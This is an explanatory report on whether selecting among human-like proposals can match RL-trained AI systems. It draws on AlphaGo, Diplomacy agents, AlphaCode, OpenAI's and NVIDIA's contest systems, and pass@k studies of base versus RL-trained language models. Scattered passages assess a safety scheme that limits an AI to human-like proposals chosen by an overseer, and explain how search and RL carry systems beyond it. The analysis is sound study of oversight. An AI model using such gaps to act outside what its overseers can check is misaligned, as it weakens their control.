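In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on move 37, placing a stone diagonally next to an opposing stone. The move stunned many professionals, according to a textbook chapter published by Manning, and Lee studied the board for 12 minutes before he answered. AlphaGo's policy network rated it as a move a human would be very unlikely to play.

The search formula allows for this. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy network gives a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that all the moves look equally good at first. The search then tries moves roughly in proportion to their probabilities, so this one gets its first try after about 10,000 simulations. From then on its average score counts as much as any other move's. Suppose it consistently leads to a chance of winning 2.5 percentage points higher than the alternatives. With AlphaGo's setting of c = 5,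 it would overtake a move that the policy network rated at 40% after about 20,000 simulations in all. (A later version of AlphaGo ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds.)

A strict rule against unlikely moves would have excluded it. Some Go programmers used such rules, mainly to save time. In the 2017 mailing list thread *mini-max with Policy and Value network*, Gian-Carlo Pascutto suspected that heavy pruning by a policy network had left his program with "big tactical holes". Erik van der Werf replied that his program used predicted probabilities only to prioritize moves, so with enough simulations it would eventually try every relevant one.

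### How far this was selection among human-like proposals

AlphaGo only partly fits the description of a system that selects among human-like proposals. Its policy network directed most of the search toward moves that humans would consider, which is largely why it examined thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue had in its match against Kasparov. But every legal move stayed available, and in theory this kind of search converges to perfect play given enough time, whatever the policy network prefers. The human games used to train the network therefore set no fixed ceiling on AlphaGo, but they determined how much it had to search to find a good move, which can be just as limiting in practice.

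For the same reason, the safety scheme does not ensure that the system does only what a human might do. Move 37 was brilliant, but it was the kind of action the scheme is meant to exclude.

AlphaGo's selector relied even less on human play than its proposals did. Its value network learned to predict the winner from millions of self-play games, with the rules of Go deciding each result. AlphaGo's victories therefore show that mostly human-like proposals can be good enough to beat a world-class player if the selector is very good. They don't show how well the system would play if its selector judged positions only as well as the amateurs in the training data.

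The version with playouts and no value network is better evidence on that question. Its policy network and playout model both imitated humans, and nothing in it came from RL. It was rated 2416, about 900 points above the policy network alone and nearly 500 above Crazy Stone, but nearly 500 below Fan Hui. So search over human-like moves added a lot of strength without superhuman evaluation of positions. However, each playout ended in a finished game with a definite winner, and a human overseer choosing among business plans or research proposals has no comparable result to go on.

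### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, described in the 2017 paper, learned without any human games. A single network, which started with random settings, produced both the move probabilities and the value estimates. The program played against itself, using 1,600 simulations to choose each move. Training then shifted the network's probabilities toward the moves that the search had favored, and its value estimates toward the actual results of the games. The improved network made the next round of search stronger. This resembles bootstrapping without humans, since each new network imitates the previous one assisted by search.

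After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours, it played that version under the conditions of the Lee match and won 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning method but had started from human games, and it had recently won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

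| Program | Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | Policy network imitates them | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | Policy network imitates them | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Starting point for RL | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone without search | None | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's network without any search was almost as strong as the full system that had beaten Fan Hui. RL had trained the network to produce directly much of what the earlier program had to find by searching. Adding search raised its rating by another 2,100 Elo points. The gains from giving the 2015 program more hardware were small by comparison.

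Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games and combined it with search. This network predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, while the self-taught network predicted 49.0% after three days of training. But the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours. The self-taught network was also better at predicting who had won the professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

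Among networks trained on human moves, those that predicted the moves more accurately also played better. In the 2016 experiments, raising the policy network's prediction accuracy from 54.6% to 55.9% increased its win rate against a fixed opponent from 36% to 67%. But a program can also improve by playing less like humans. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals had not known.

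"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" (2017) suggests that human data may impose a ceiling on systems trained to imitate it, and its results are consistent with that. They don't measure the ceiling of selection, however, because the network trained on human games learned both its move proposals and its position evaluations from them. The reported match did not test those proposals with AlphaGo Zero's evaluations. The result against Master doesn't isolate the effect of human-like proposals either, since Master also used hand-designed features and playouts that AlphaGo Zero did without. Master also started from human games and still far surpassed human players, so starting with human data doesn't prevent superhuman play if RL can change the generator afterwards.

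AlphaGo Zero's play also remained quite human. The larger network's top-ranked move matched the professional's choice 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the smaller and weaker network's. Professionals may have seriously considered many of the moves that didn't match. A large part of superhuman Go may therefore consist of choosing better among familiar moves, although these figures can't establish how large.

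### Search that stays close to human play

In AlphaGo, the preference for human moves weakens as the search goes on. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried to preserve this preference in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* because they wanted programs that play well but that people can still understand and cooperate with.

They started from a weakness of pure imitation, which is that it has trouble matching strong players. The chess imitators called Maia, which learn from players in narrow rating bands, seem to outplay the weakest players they copy but fall short of the stronger ones. Go imitators trained on top players' games also fall short of the players they copy. A likely reason is that strong players look ahead, and a network that picks moves without searching ahead can't fully reproduce the results of their calculation.

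Jacob and colleagues therefore added a short search of 50 simulations to networks trained on human games. The search used the networks' move probabilities and value estimates, so both the proposals and their evaluation were learned from human games. The constant c controlled how strongly the search favored human moves. In the table, "match" is the share of human moves predicted correctly, and "wins" is the result against the same network without search. The Go network learned from professional games and the chess network from games by players rated 1900 to 1999.

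| Value of c | Go: match | Go: wins | Chess: match | Chess: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 57.8% | – | 53.2% | – |
| 10 | 58.1% | 73.2% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| 5 | 58.3% | 80.5% | 54.0% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 87.6% | 54.3% | 88.0% |
| 1 | 58.1% | 94.6% | 53.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 96.4% | 52.4% | 94.4% |

Over most of this range, search made the programs both stronger and more human-like. At c = 1, the Go program won almost 95% of its games, a lead of about 500 Elo points, and predicted professionals' moves slightly better than the raw network did. It became less human-like than the raw network only at the lowest setting.

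But much of this gain may only have brought the imitators up to the level of the people they copied. Without search, the strongest Maia model was hundreds of rating points weaker than the players it imitated, and Jacob and colleagues didn't test their programs against human players. In chess, search improved predictions most for the higher-rated players, which also suggests that it was restoring calculation that the humans had done.

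### Diplomacy and playing with people

For Diplomacy, the same team explicitly steered its program toward human play. Seven players in this board game compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and all reveal their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves. The program searched only among up to 30 actions per player, chosen from those that a network trained on human games rated most likely. Another network trained on human games evaluated the results. This is much closer than AlphaGo to strict selection among human-like proposals.

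The new search method subtracts a penalty from an agent's expected score. The penalty is λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, here the agent's choices from the human model's. If the expected scores Q(a) are fixed, the best policy under this rule is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the probability that the human model gives to action a. An action with probability zero stays at zero however good it is. An action with probability 1 in 10,000 becomes as likely as one with 40% if its expected score is λ · ln(4000) higher. Scores run from 0 to 1, so at λ = 0.1 it needs an advantage of 0.83, which is most of a whole win. At λ = 0.001 it needs less than 0.01.

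At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders as well as the pure imitator did. Against six copies of that imitator, it scored 1.4 times as much as another copy would have in the same role. At λ = 0.001, it was less human-like but much stronger. In games among a mixed pool of eight programs, it averaged 32.9% of the points, compared with 7.9% for the imitator. A search with no penalty, choosing from the same kind of shortlist, averaged 31.3% and predicted human orders less well. Staying fairly close to human play therefore did not weaken the program here and may have made it slightly stronger.

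Jacob's team had left open what would happen if the method were combined with RL. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, with an agent called Diplodocus. It learned by playing against itself, but the penalty kept the simulated players near a fixed model of human play. The researchers entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. In each game, one program played against six humans, who didn't know which player was the program.

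The two versions came first and third by Elo rating among the 43 participants with at least five games. They averaged 27% and 26% of the points, where an equal share would be 14%. The margins of error were too large to show that either was better than the best humans. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked one of the two versions as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

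RL moved Diplodocus away from strict selection among human proposals. Training changed the network that suggested its actions, and in actual play the agent used a very weak penalty (λ = 0.0001 after the first turn), though it used stronger penalties when modeling the other players. Even so, one version became a much stronger player during training while still predicting human moves well.

An agent called DORA, trained without human games, ranked only 32nd in the same tournament. Earlier work had found that this kind of training produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, as it had in Go. In the seven-player game, an agent's success depends on how others respond to its offers of cooperation, and the conventions DORA had developed with copies of itself were of little use with people. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute Diplodocus's better results partly to its more realistic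 model of how humans play.

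## Competitive programming: from AlphaCode's million samples to contest winners

AlphaGo chose one move at a time, running a search before each choice. Programming contests test a simpler method, generating many complete answers and keeping the best ones.

Contestants write programs to solve problems that are each described in several paragraphs. A server runs each submitted program on hidden tests, and the program has to give the right output on every test within time and memory limits. The problem statement usually includes one or two example inputs with their correct outputs, so contestants can check a program before submitting it. Thousands of people enter these contests, so it is easy to compare an AI system's results with human ones.

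### How AlphaCode worked

Google DeepMind's AlphaCode, described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), was the first system to perform competitively against people. Li and colleagues trained its generator, a language model, first to predict 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub and then on 13,328 contest problems, with an average of more than 900 human submissions each.

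Many of those submissions were wrong. The training data labeled each one as correct or incorrect, and the prompt always specified a correct solution when AlphaCode generated programs, so it imitated contestants' successful attempts. The training method, GOLD, is technically a form of RL, but it uses only recorded human programs and concentrates the model on solutions to which it already assigns high probability. AlphaCode was never rewarded for a program it had written itself, so its proposals were human-like in a fairly strict sense.

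For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make the programs more varied, Li and colleagues added a random difficulty rating and random topic labels to each prompt.

The first selector ran every program on the example inputs and rejected the roughly 99% that gave a wrong output. On about one problem in ten, no program passed. On many others, thousands or tens of thousands passed, because a program can easily get one or two small examples right and still be wrong.

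A second selector grouped the remaining programs by behavior. Another model, trained to write test inputs, generated new ones, and programs that gave the same outputs on all of them went into the same cluster. AlphaCode then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten programs. This amounts to a vote, and Li and colleagues suggest it worked because incorrect programs go wrong in many different ways.

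Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on ten contests held in December 2021 on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants. Its average ranking was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle. Its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of people who had competed in the previous six months. It made an average of 2.4 submissions per solved problem. Removing the limit of ten submissions improved its average ranking only to the top 48.8% and raised the average to 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

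Without selection, the generator was much worse than the people it imitated. Fewer than 1% of its programs passed even the examples, whereas 27% of human C++ submissions and 47% of human Python submissions in the training data were fully correct. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaCode, because people also select, by choosing which problems to attempt and discarding bad drafts before submitting. But AlphaCode needed far more selection to reach a similar level.

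### What another percentage point cost

Li and colleagues also measured how many problems AlphaCode solved with different numbers of samples. The table gives results for the largest model, which had 41 billion parameters and could submit at most ten programs per problem, regardless of the number of samples. The validation and test problems were all newer than the training data.

| Samples per problem | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
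|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation problems, filtering only | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| Validation problems, filtering and clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |
| Test problems, filtering and clustering | 16.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% | – |

The solve rate rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the number of samples, a pattern known as log-linear scaling. In the middle row, a thousand times as many samples added 13.2 percentage points, an average of 4.4 for each tenfold increase.

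Each further point therefore takes more samples than the last. The first tenfold increase added 5.2 points, so going from 21% to 22% takes about 1.6 times as many samples, or 560 more. The last tenfold increase added only 2.4 points. At that rate, going from 34.2% to 35.2% takes 2.6 times as many samples, or 1.6 million more. To solve half of the problems, AlphaCode would need about 4 billion samples per problem if it kept gaining 4.4 points per tenfold increase, and about 4 trillion at 2.4 points.

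The share of problems solved rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of samples because problems vary enormously in p, the chance that one sample is correct. This chance may be one in a hundred for an easy problem and one in ten million for a hard one. For a single problem, pass@k climbs steeply from near zero to near one around 1/p samples. If about 5% of the problems fall into each tenfold range of p, every tenfold increase in samples makes about another 5% solvable.

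The curve flattened somewhat at high sample counts when AlphaCode could submit only ten programs, because a larger batch also contains more wrong programs that pass the examples. Li and colleagues found a large gap between their selection method and a perfect selector, which would solve every problem that had a correct program in the batch. When they submitted ten randomly chosen programs without filtering, drawing more samples made no difference.

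They also measured the effects of training and selection separately, using a smaller model with a billion parameters. With a million samples per problem, a version with basic training solved 19.6% of the validation problems. Improvements to its training and prompts raised this to 24.2%, and clustering raised it to 28.4%. With only a thousand samples, the same improvements nearly doubled the solve rate, from 6.7% to 12.4%, but clustering added nothing because so few programs passed the filter that there was little to choose between.

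These solve rates are somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues examined one accepted program for each of 50 problems and found that 4% were wrong and another 42% were correct but too slow. The Codeforces rankings aren't inflated this way, since the site ran its own tests.

### AlphaCode 2

A year later, the same approach did much better with a better generator. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system built on Gemini Pro, then one of Google's main language models, and trained further with GOLD on about 15,000 problems and 30 million human programs. Like AlphaCode, it wrote up to a million programs per problem, discarded those that failed the example tests and clustered the rest. A scoring model, also based on Gemini Pro, then chose the most promising program from each of the ten largest clusters.

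AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 Codeforces contests, while AlphaCode solved 25%. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 would have beaten 85% of the contestants on average, compared with 46% for AlphaCode.

In *Google Gemini Announced*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter questioned the percentile, arguing that a human would lose points for failed attempts and that AlphaCode 2 apparently had not. The objection seems reasonable, since Li and colleagues had simulated penalties for both time and wrong submissions for the first AlphaCode, but the AlphaCode 2 team described only a time penalty. That penalty assumed that the system would finish sampling for its last problem after two hours.

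The assumption about time may matter more than the missing penalty. The first AlphaCode made only about 1.4 failed submissions for each problem it solved. But its average ranking would have been anywhere from the top 48.4% to the top 77.2%, depending on how long one assumes it took. The 43% solve rate doesn't depend on either assumption. (The commenter also suspected that the training data contained solutions to the test problems, which the AlphaCode team denied.)

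AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match what AlphaCode did with a million. The filter removed about 95% of the programs, leaving around five out of 100, and AlphaCode 2 could have submitted all five. The scoring model could hardly have helped with so few programs left, so a better generator accounts for nearly all of the 10,000-fold reduction in samples.

AlphaCode 2 solved about 25% of the problems with 100 samples and 43% with a million, a gain of about 4.5 points per tenfold increase in samples. Its better generator gave it a higher starting score than AlphaCode's, but more samples raised the score at almost the same rate as they had for AlphaCode on its validation problems.

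The team also tested selection with human help. When programmers specified extra properties that a correct program should have, the system's estimated ranking rose above the 90th percentile. The programmers improved the selection without writing the answer themselves, though someone who can name such properties already understands a good part of the problem.

### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares a hand-built selection method with further training. It tests models that RL had taught to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. One of them, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 with extra RL on programming problems. OpenAI built it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for secondary school students.

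The table gives ratings in simulated Codeforces contests. GPT-4o had no such training in reasoning.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi without selection | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public examples | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with its full selection method | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

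Selection raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, 285 of which came from running candidate programs on the public examples. The total gain was about the same as the 415-point improvement from o1-preview to o1. The next model, o3, had more RL and no hand-built selection method, and it scored 510 points higher than the complete o1-ioi system.

At the IOI, contestants have two five-hour sessions to solve six problems, each worth 100 points. Each problem has several subtasks, such as versions with small and large inputs. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

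The o1-ioi system competed under these rules. It sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask, clustered them by their outputs on 256 model-written inputs, and ranked them using a learned scoring model and test results. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average.

When El-Kishky and colleagues allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 362 without a selection method, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. Its generator could therefore write programs good enough for a gold medal. Choosing submissions at random scored 206 points lower, and the selection method recovered 57 of those points, or 28%, leaving most of the good programs unsubmitted.

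The researchers later ran o3 on the same six problems with a limit of 50 submissions. It generated 1,024 programs per problem, and they submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. With this much simpler rule, o3 scored 396 points.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that RL had made the hand-built method unnecessary. But o3 had also learned to do some of the selecting itself. On problems where answers were hard to check, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared that program's outputs with those of the fast one it would submit. The team had designed similar checks by hand for o1-ioi. If we compare only the two systems' scores, we count o3's ability to reject its own bad drafts as an improvement in the generator.

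By 2025, OpenAI's systems needed few submissions. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a contest for university teams, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), said that the system solved 11 problems on the first try and needed nine submissions for the hardest. He said it chose its own submissions without any selection method built for the contest. OpenAI also reached a gold-medal score at that year's IOI with general-purpose models not trained for the contest, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025).

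Hand-built selection was still useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score at the same IOI with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, by sampling many solutions, clustering them by behavior and ranking the results. When some of the same NVIDIA researchers later tested the model with a single answer per problem, it averaged about 244 points, below the gold threshold of 438.

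### NVIDIA's system at IOI 2026

In August 2026, an NVIDIA system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI problems during the contest, before the problems became public. The best human score was 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China (Global Times, *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics*, 2026). Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system had outscored every human on an IOI problem set (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026).

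The system followed the contestants' time limits, 50-submission limit and ban on internet access, but it was not an official entrant and the organizers didn't supervise the run. It also used up to 760 NVIDIA processors at once, so it did not compete with the same resources as the human contestants.

The generator, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, has 550 billion parameters. Ficek and colleagues trained it for programming contests by supervised learning alone, meaning that it learned to reproduce worked solutions. They then used a method called GenCorrect, which has five rounds for each problem:

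1. The model writes up to 200 programs.
2. The system selects ten that compile and differ from each other as much as possible.
3. It submits them and receives their scores on each subtask.
4. The model sees some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and writes the next 200. The prompt tells it to concentrate on one unsolved subtask.

In the last round of the live run, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and the system chose the final ten by running all 1,000 on test inputs the model had written. The system therefore generated at most 1,800 programs per problem, compared with AlphaCode's million.

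The scores change what the model writes next, so this method does more than select from a fixed set of proposals. It also relies on the contest's grader, which is an unusually good selector. Ficek and colleagues measured the effect on the IOI 2025 problems with two versions of their system, Nano-CC and Ultra-CC. Nano-CC uses a smaller model that was also trained with RL on programming problems. The version of Ultra-CC they tested differed slightly from the one that competed in 2026.

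| Average points at IOI 2025 (out of 600) | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After supervised training | 280 | 304 |
| After RL | 291 | – |
| After the first round of GenCorrect | 361 | 344 |
| After five rounds of GenCorrect | 468 | 502 |
| Best of 200 independent answers, all submitted | 461 | 505 |

For Ultra-CC, GenCorrect added almost 200 points, while contest training added only about 30. The bottom row shows the score a perfect selector could achieve with 200 samples. GenCorrect came within three points of that score with 50 submissions, although it generated up to 1,000 programs.

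The gap between the two models grew from 13 points with one answer each to 44 points with 200 samples. Li and colleagues had similarly found that larger AlphaCode models gained more from additional samples. Comparing single answers can therefore understate how much better one generator is than another when a system selects among many samples.

Detailed feedback probably also helped. At the 2025 university contest, where a program either solves the whole problem or fails, GenCorrect raised Ultra-CC's average only from 9.0 to 9.6 problems out of 12 and stopped helping after two rounds. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail result gave the model too little information to improve its programs.

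For the live run, they chose a worse generator so they could draw the large batches of samples GenCorrect needed within the contest's time limits. Storing the model's numbers less precisely made it 3.7 times faster, but reduced its score with one answer per problem from about 356 to 317 points on the 2025 problems.

The special changes for the live run may not have mattered much. After the contest, the team ran the standard five rounds on the 2026 problems five times and scored between 495.0 and 545.8, averaging 521.7. The lowest score was slightly below the best human's.

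### Whether its proposals were human-like

Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC learned from contest problems written by people, but the reasoning it imitated came from other language models' worked solutions. The version that competed used solutions by GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The version in the table above used 477,642 solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another Chinese model.

That reasoning looks little like human work. GLM-5.2's answers to the IOI 2025 problems averaged about 86,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and no contestant could write that much in a five-hour session. Models of this kind generally acquire their long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning (RL). Ultra-CC also started from a version of Nemotron that NVIDIA calls its "RLVR-teacher", after RL with verifiable rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. "Supervised training alone" is therefore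 accurate only for the last stage, in which the model imitated other machines.

The short C++ programs the model submits may well be ones a strong human contestant would write, although nobody seems to have measured this. Nothing in the training kept them human-like, however, so an overseer couldn't treat the model's having learned by imitation as a guarantee that they are.

When each gave a single answer, the student still averaged only 59.4% of the points at IOI 2025, compared with 66.0% for GLM-5.2, the teacher whose solutions it was trained on. Many samples and the grader's feedback then took the student well beyond what its teacher could do in one attempt, much as search did for AlphaGo's policy network.

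For the same reason, RL probably contributed more to Nano-CC than the 11 points it added directly. Supervised training added 150 points, but the model that wrote the training data had probably gained much of its own ability from RL. Training on that model's solutions passed the ability on to Nano-CC without repeating the RL.

### The AtCoder finals

OpenAI's system had beaten some of the world's best adult programmers a month earlier. AtCoder, a Japanese contest website, invites 12 finalists to each division of its annual World Tour Finals. In July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions in an exhibition match, as Understanding AI reported in *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

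In the algorithm division, contestants have seven hours to find exact, efficient solutions to difficult problems. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, scoring 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No human finalist solved problem C or E. The point values on AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* page imply that the best human solved the other three.

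The system solved three of the problems quickly, but it took about three hours and several failed attempts to solve problem D, and even longer to solve E. Under AtCoder's rules, each failed attempt only adds five minutes to a penalty that breaks ties between contestants with equal scores. A system that generates many plausible programs can therefore use the official grader to help select among them, although human finalists could do the same.

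In the heuristic division, contestants try to get the highest score they can on one open-ended problem. Evolutionary program search, which repeatedly selects and modifies programs, works on similar problems. In 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat an OpenAI model in this division. In 2026, the organizers chose a problem meant to favor humans, but OpenAI still won easily. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

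Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the algorithm system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of software for using more computation during the contest. He added that OpenAI's systems couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier. Such rapid improvement suggests a better generator, but we can't tell how much selection added without knowing how many programs the system wrote.

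### How much of the rise came from selection

Most of the rise came from better generators. AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 used similar selection methods and the same number of samples, but AlphaCode 2's solve rate was 18 percentage points higher. On Codeforces, training raised the rating of OpenAI's models by 999 points, from 808 to 1807, before any selection. Selection then added 407 points to o1-ioi's rating.

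Selection still mattered for the strongest systems, though. Ultra-CC's average score at IOI 2025 was far below the gold threshold with one answer per problem and well above it with GenCorrect. The effects of better generation and selection can't simply be added together, because a better generator gives the selector better programs to choose from. AlphaCode's generator would have been almost useless without selection, while OpenAI's 2025 system could often submit its first answer.

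For human-like proposals, the evidence is older and much weaker. AlphaCode 2 is the strongest of these systems whose programming training came mainly from human programs, and it reached an estimated 85th percentile, or the 90th with human help. If it kept gaining 4.5 points for every tenfold increase in samples, solving 90% of its test problems would take more than ten quadrillion samples for each problem. All the systems that did better had learned from RL, or from the output of models that probably had. (Whether RL gives a model new abilities or mainly makes rare successes common is a separate dispute.)

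This may reflect AlphaCode 2's training data more than human imitation in general. Its contest data consisted mostly of finished programs, without the notes, failed ideas and small hand-worked examples that led people to them. AlphaCode 2 therefore had to produce in one pass what a person might have spent an hour working out. A model trained to imitate full records of how good programmers think might do considerably better and need far fewer samples to select from. Contest websites don't collect such records, and none of these projects tested the idea.

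## Language models before and after reinforcement learning: what resampling can and cannot reach

A base model is a language model trained to predict text that has not yet had RL. People wrote most of its training text, so it is the closest thing in wide use to a general-purpose human imitator, though developers of recent models also add some machine-written text. Its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right, is the score a perfect selector would achieve by choosing among those samples. Comparing the model's pass@k before and after RL shows what RL added.

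Comparing a base model with its RL-trained copy is the closest anyone has come to measuring the selection ceiling directly. If the base model, given enough samples, solves every problem the RL-trained copy solves, then a perfect selector could match the copy by choosing among the base model's human-like proposals. No real selector is perfect, and the test only works on problems with checkable answers.

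Models keep solving new problems even after drawing a surprisingly large number of samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. Across several tasks and models, coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew over four orders of magnitude. The rise was often linear in the logarithm of the number of samples, as it had been for AlphaCode's solve rate. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs and requests, one model solved 15.9% of the problems with one sample and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

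### Base models overtake their RL-trained copies

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared many models before and after RL with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and an automatic check gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or, for code, passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.

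The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from school problems (GSM8K) to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for secondary school students. The researchers drew up to 128 samples per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the hardest. The RL-trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points with 128 samples. Another RL-trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 with one sample, but fell behind as the number of samples grew.

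Tests on programming problems and questions about images gave similar results. But the models in those tests had already learned to follow instructions before RL, so these tests measure human imitation less directly.

The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. After RL it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the model solved one new problem after RL and no longer solved four that it had solved before. Yue and colleagues also checked, for only two problems, how likely the base model was to write the RL-trained model's responses, and found that they resembled the responses it was already most likely to write.

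They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and tested it at intervals on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 sample | Solved with 256 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL nearly tripled the model's accuracy with one sample but reduced the number of problems it could solve with 256 samples. The reduction was small at first. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six RL methods that Yue and colleagues tried scored slightly above the base model with 256 samples.

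The first and last columns also show how much a selector could gain. A perfect selector choosing among 256 samples from the model before RL would solve 69% of the problems, over 40 percentage points more than any of the six RL methods solved in one attempt.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised the model's score with one sample from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 samples per problem the base model solved 61.6% and the RL-trained model 61.4%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the base model was slightly ahead with 256 samples.

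Distillation, which trains a model to reproduce a stronger model's responses, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every k. A base model's coverage therefore limits what the network finds by itself, but a network of that size can learn more than this from a stronger model.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, studied what a student model learns from its teacher. They trained one student only on the teacher's answers to questions that the student could already sometimes answer. Its accuracy improved, but the range of questions it could solve did not. A model that DeepSeek had distilled from a reported 800,000 responses improved in both accuracy and range. Kim and colleagues conclude that learning a teacher's way of reasoning raises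 accuracy, while solving more problems requires new knowledge.

### How RL can lose problems

It may seem odd that training on correct answers can make a model solve fewer problems. The explanation lies in how GRPO, a common RL method, decides what to reinforce. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and each answer gets a weight:

weight = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

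Positive weights make an answer more likely and negative weights make it less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, note that a group of G answers is useful only if it contains both successes and failures, which happens with probability

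1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G,

where p is the chance that one answer is right. With eight answers, this is 94% for a problem the model solves 30% of the time, but 0.8% for one it solves once in a thousand tries.

The easier problems therefore determine most of the updates, which can make the rare correct answers to harder problems even less likely. Kim and colleagues saw this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Of the test questions that the base model had answered correctly in 65 to 128 of 256 attempts, 83% rose above 128 after RL. Of those it had answered correctly only one to four times, 61% stayed in that range and 17% fell to zero.

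Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. If RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%, the average score with one sample rises from 15.5% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 samples falls from 96% to 50%.

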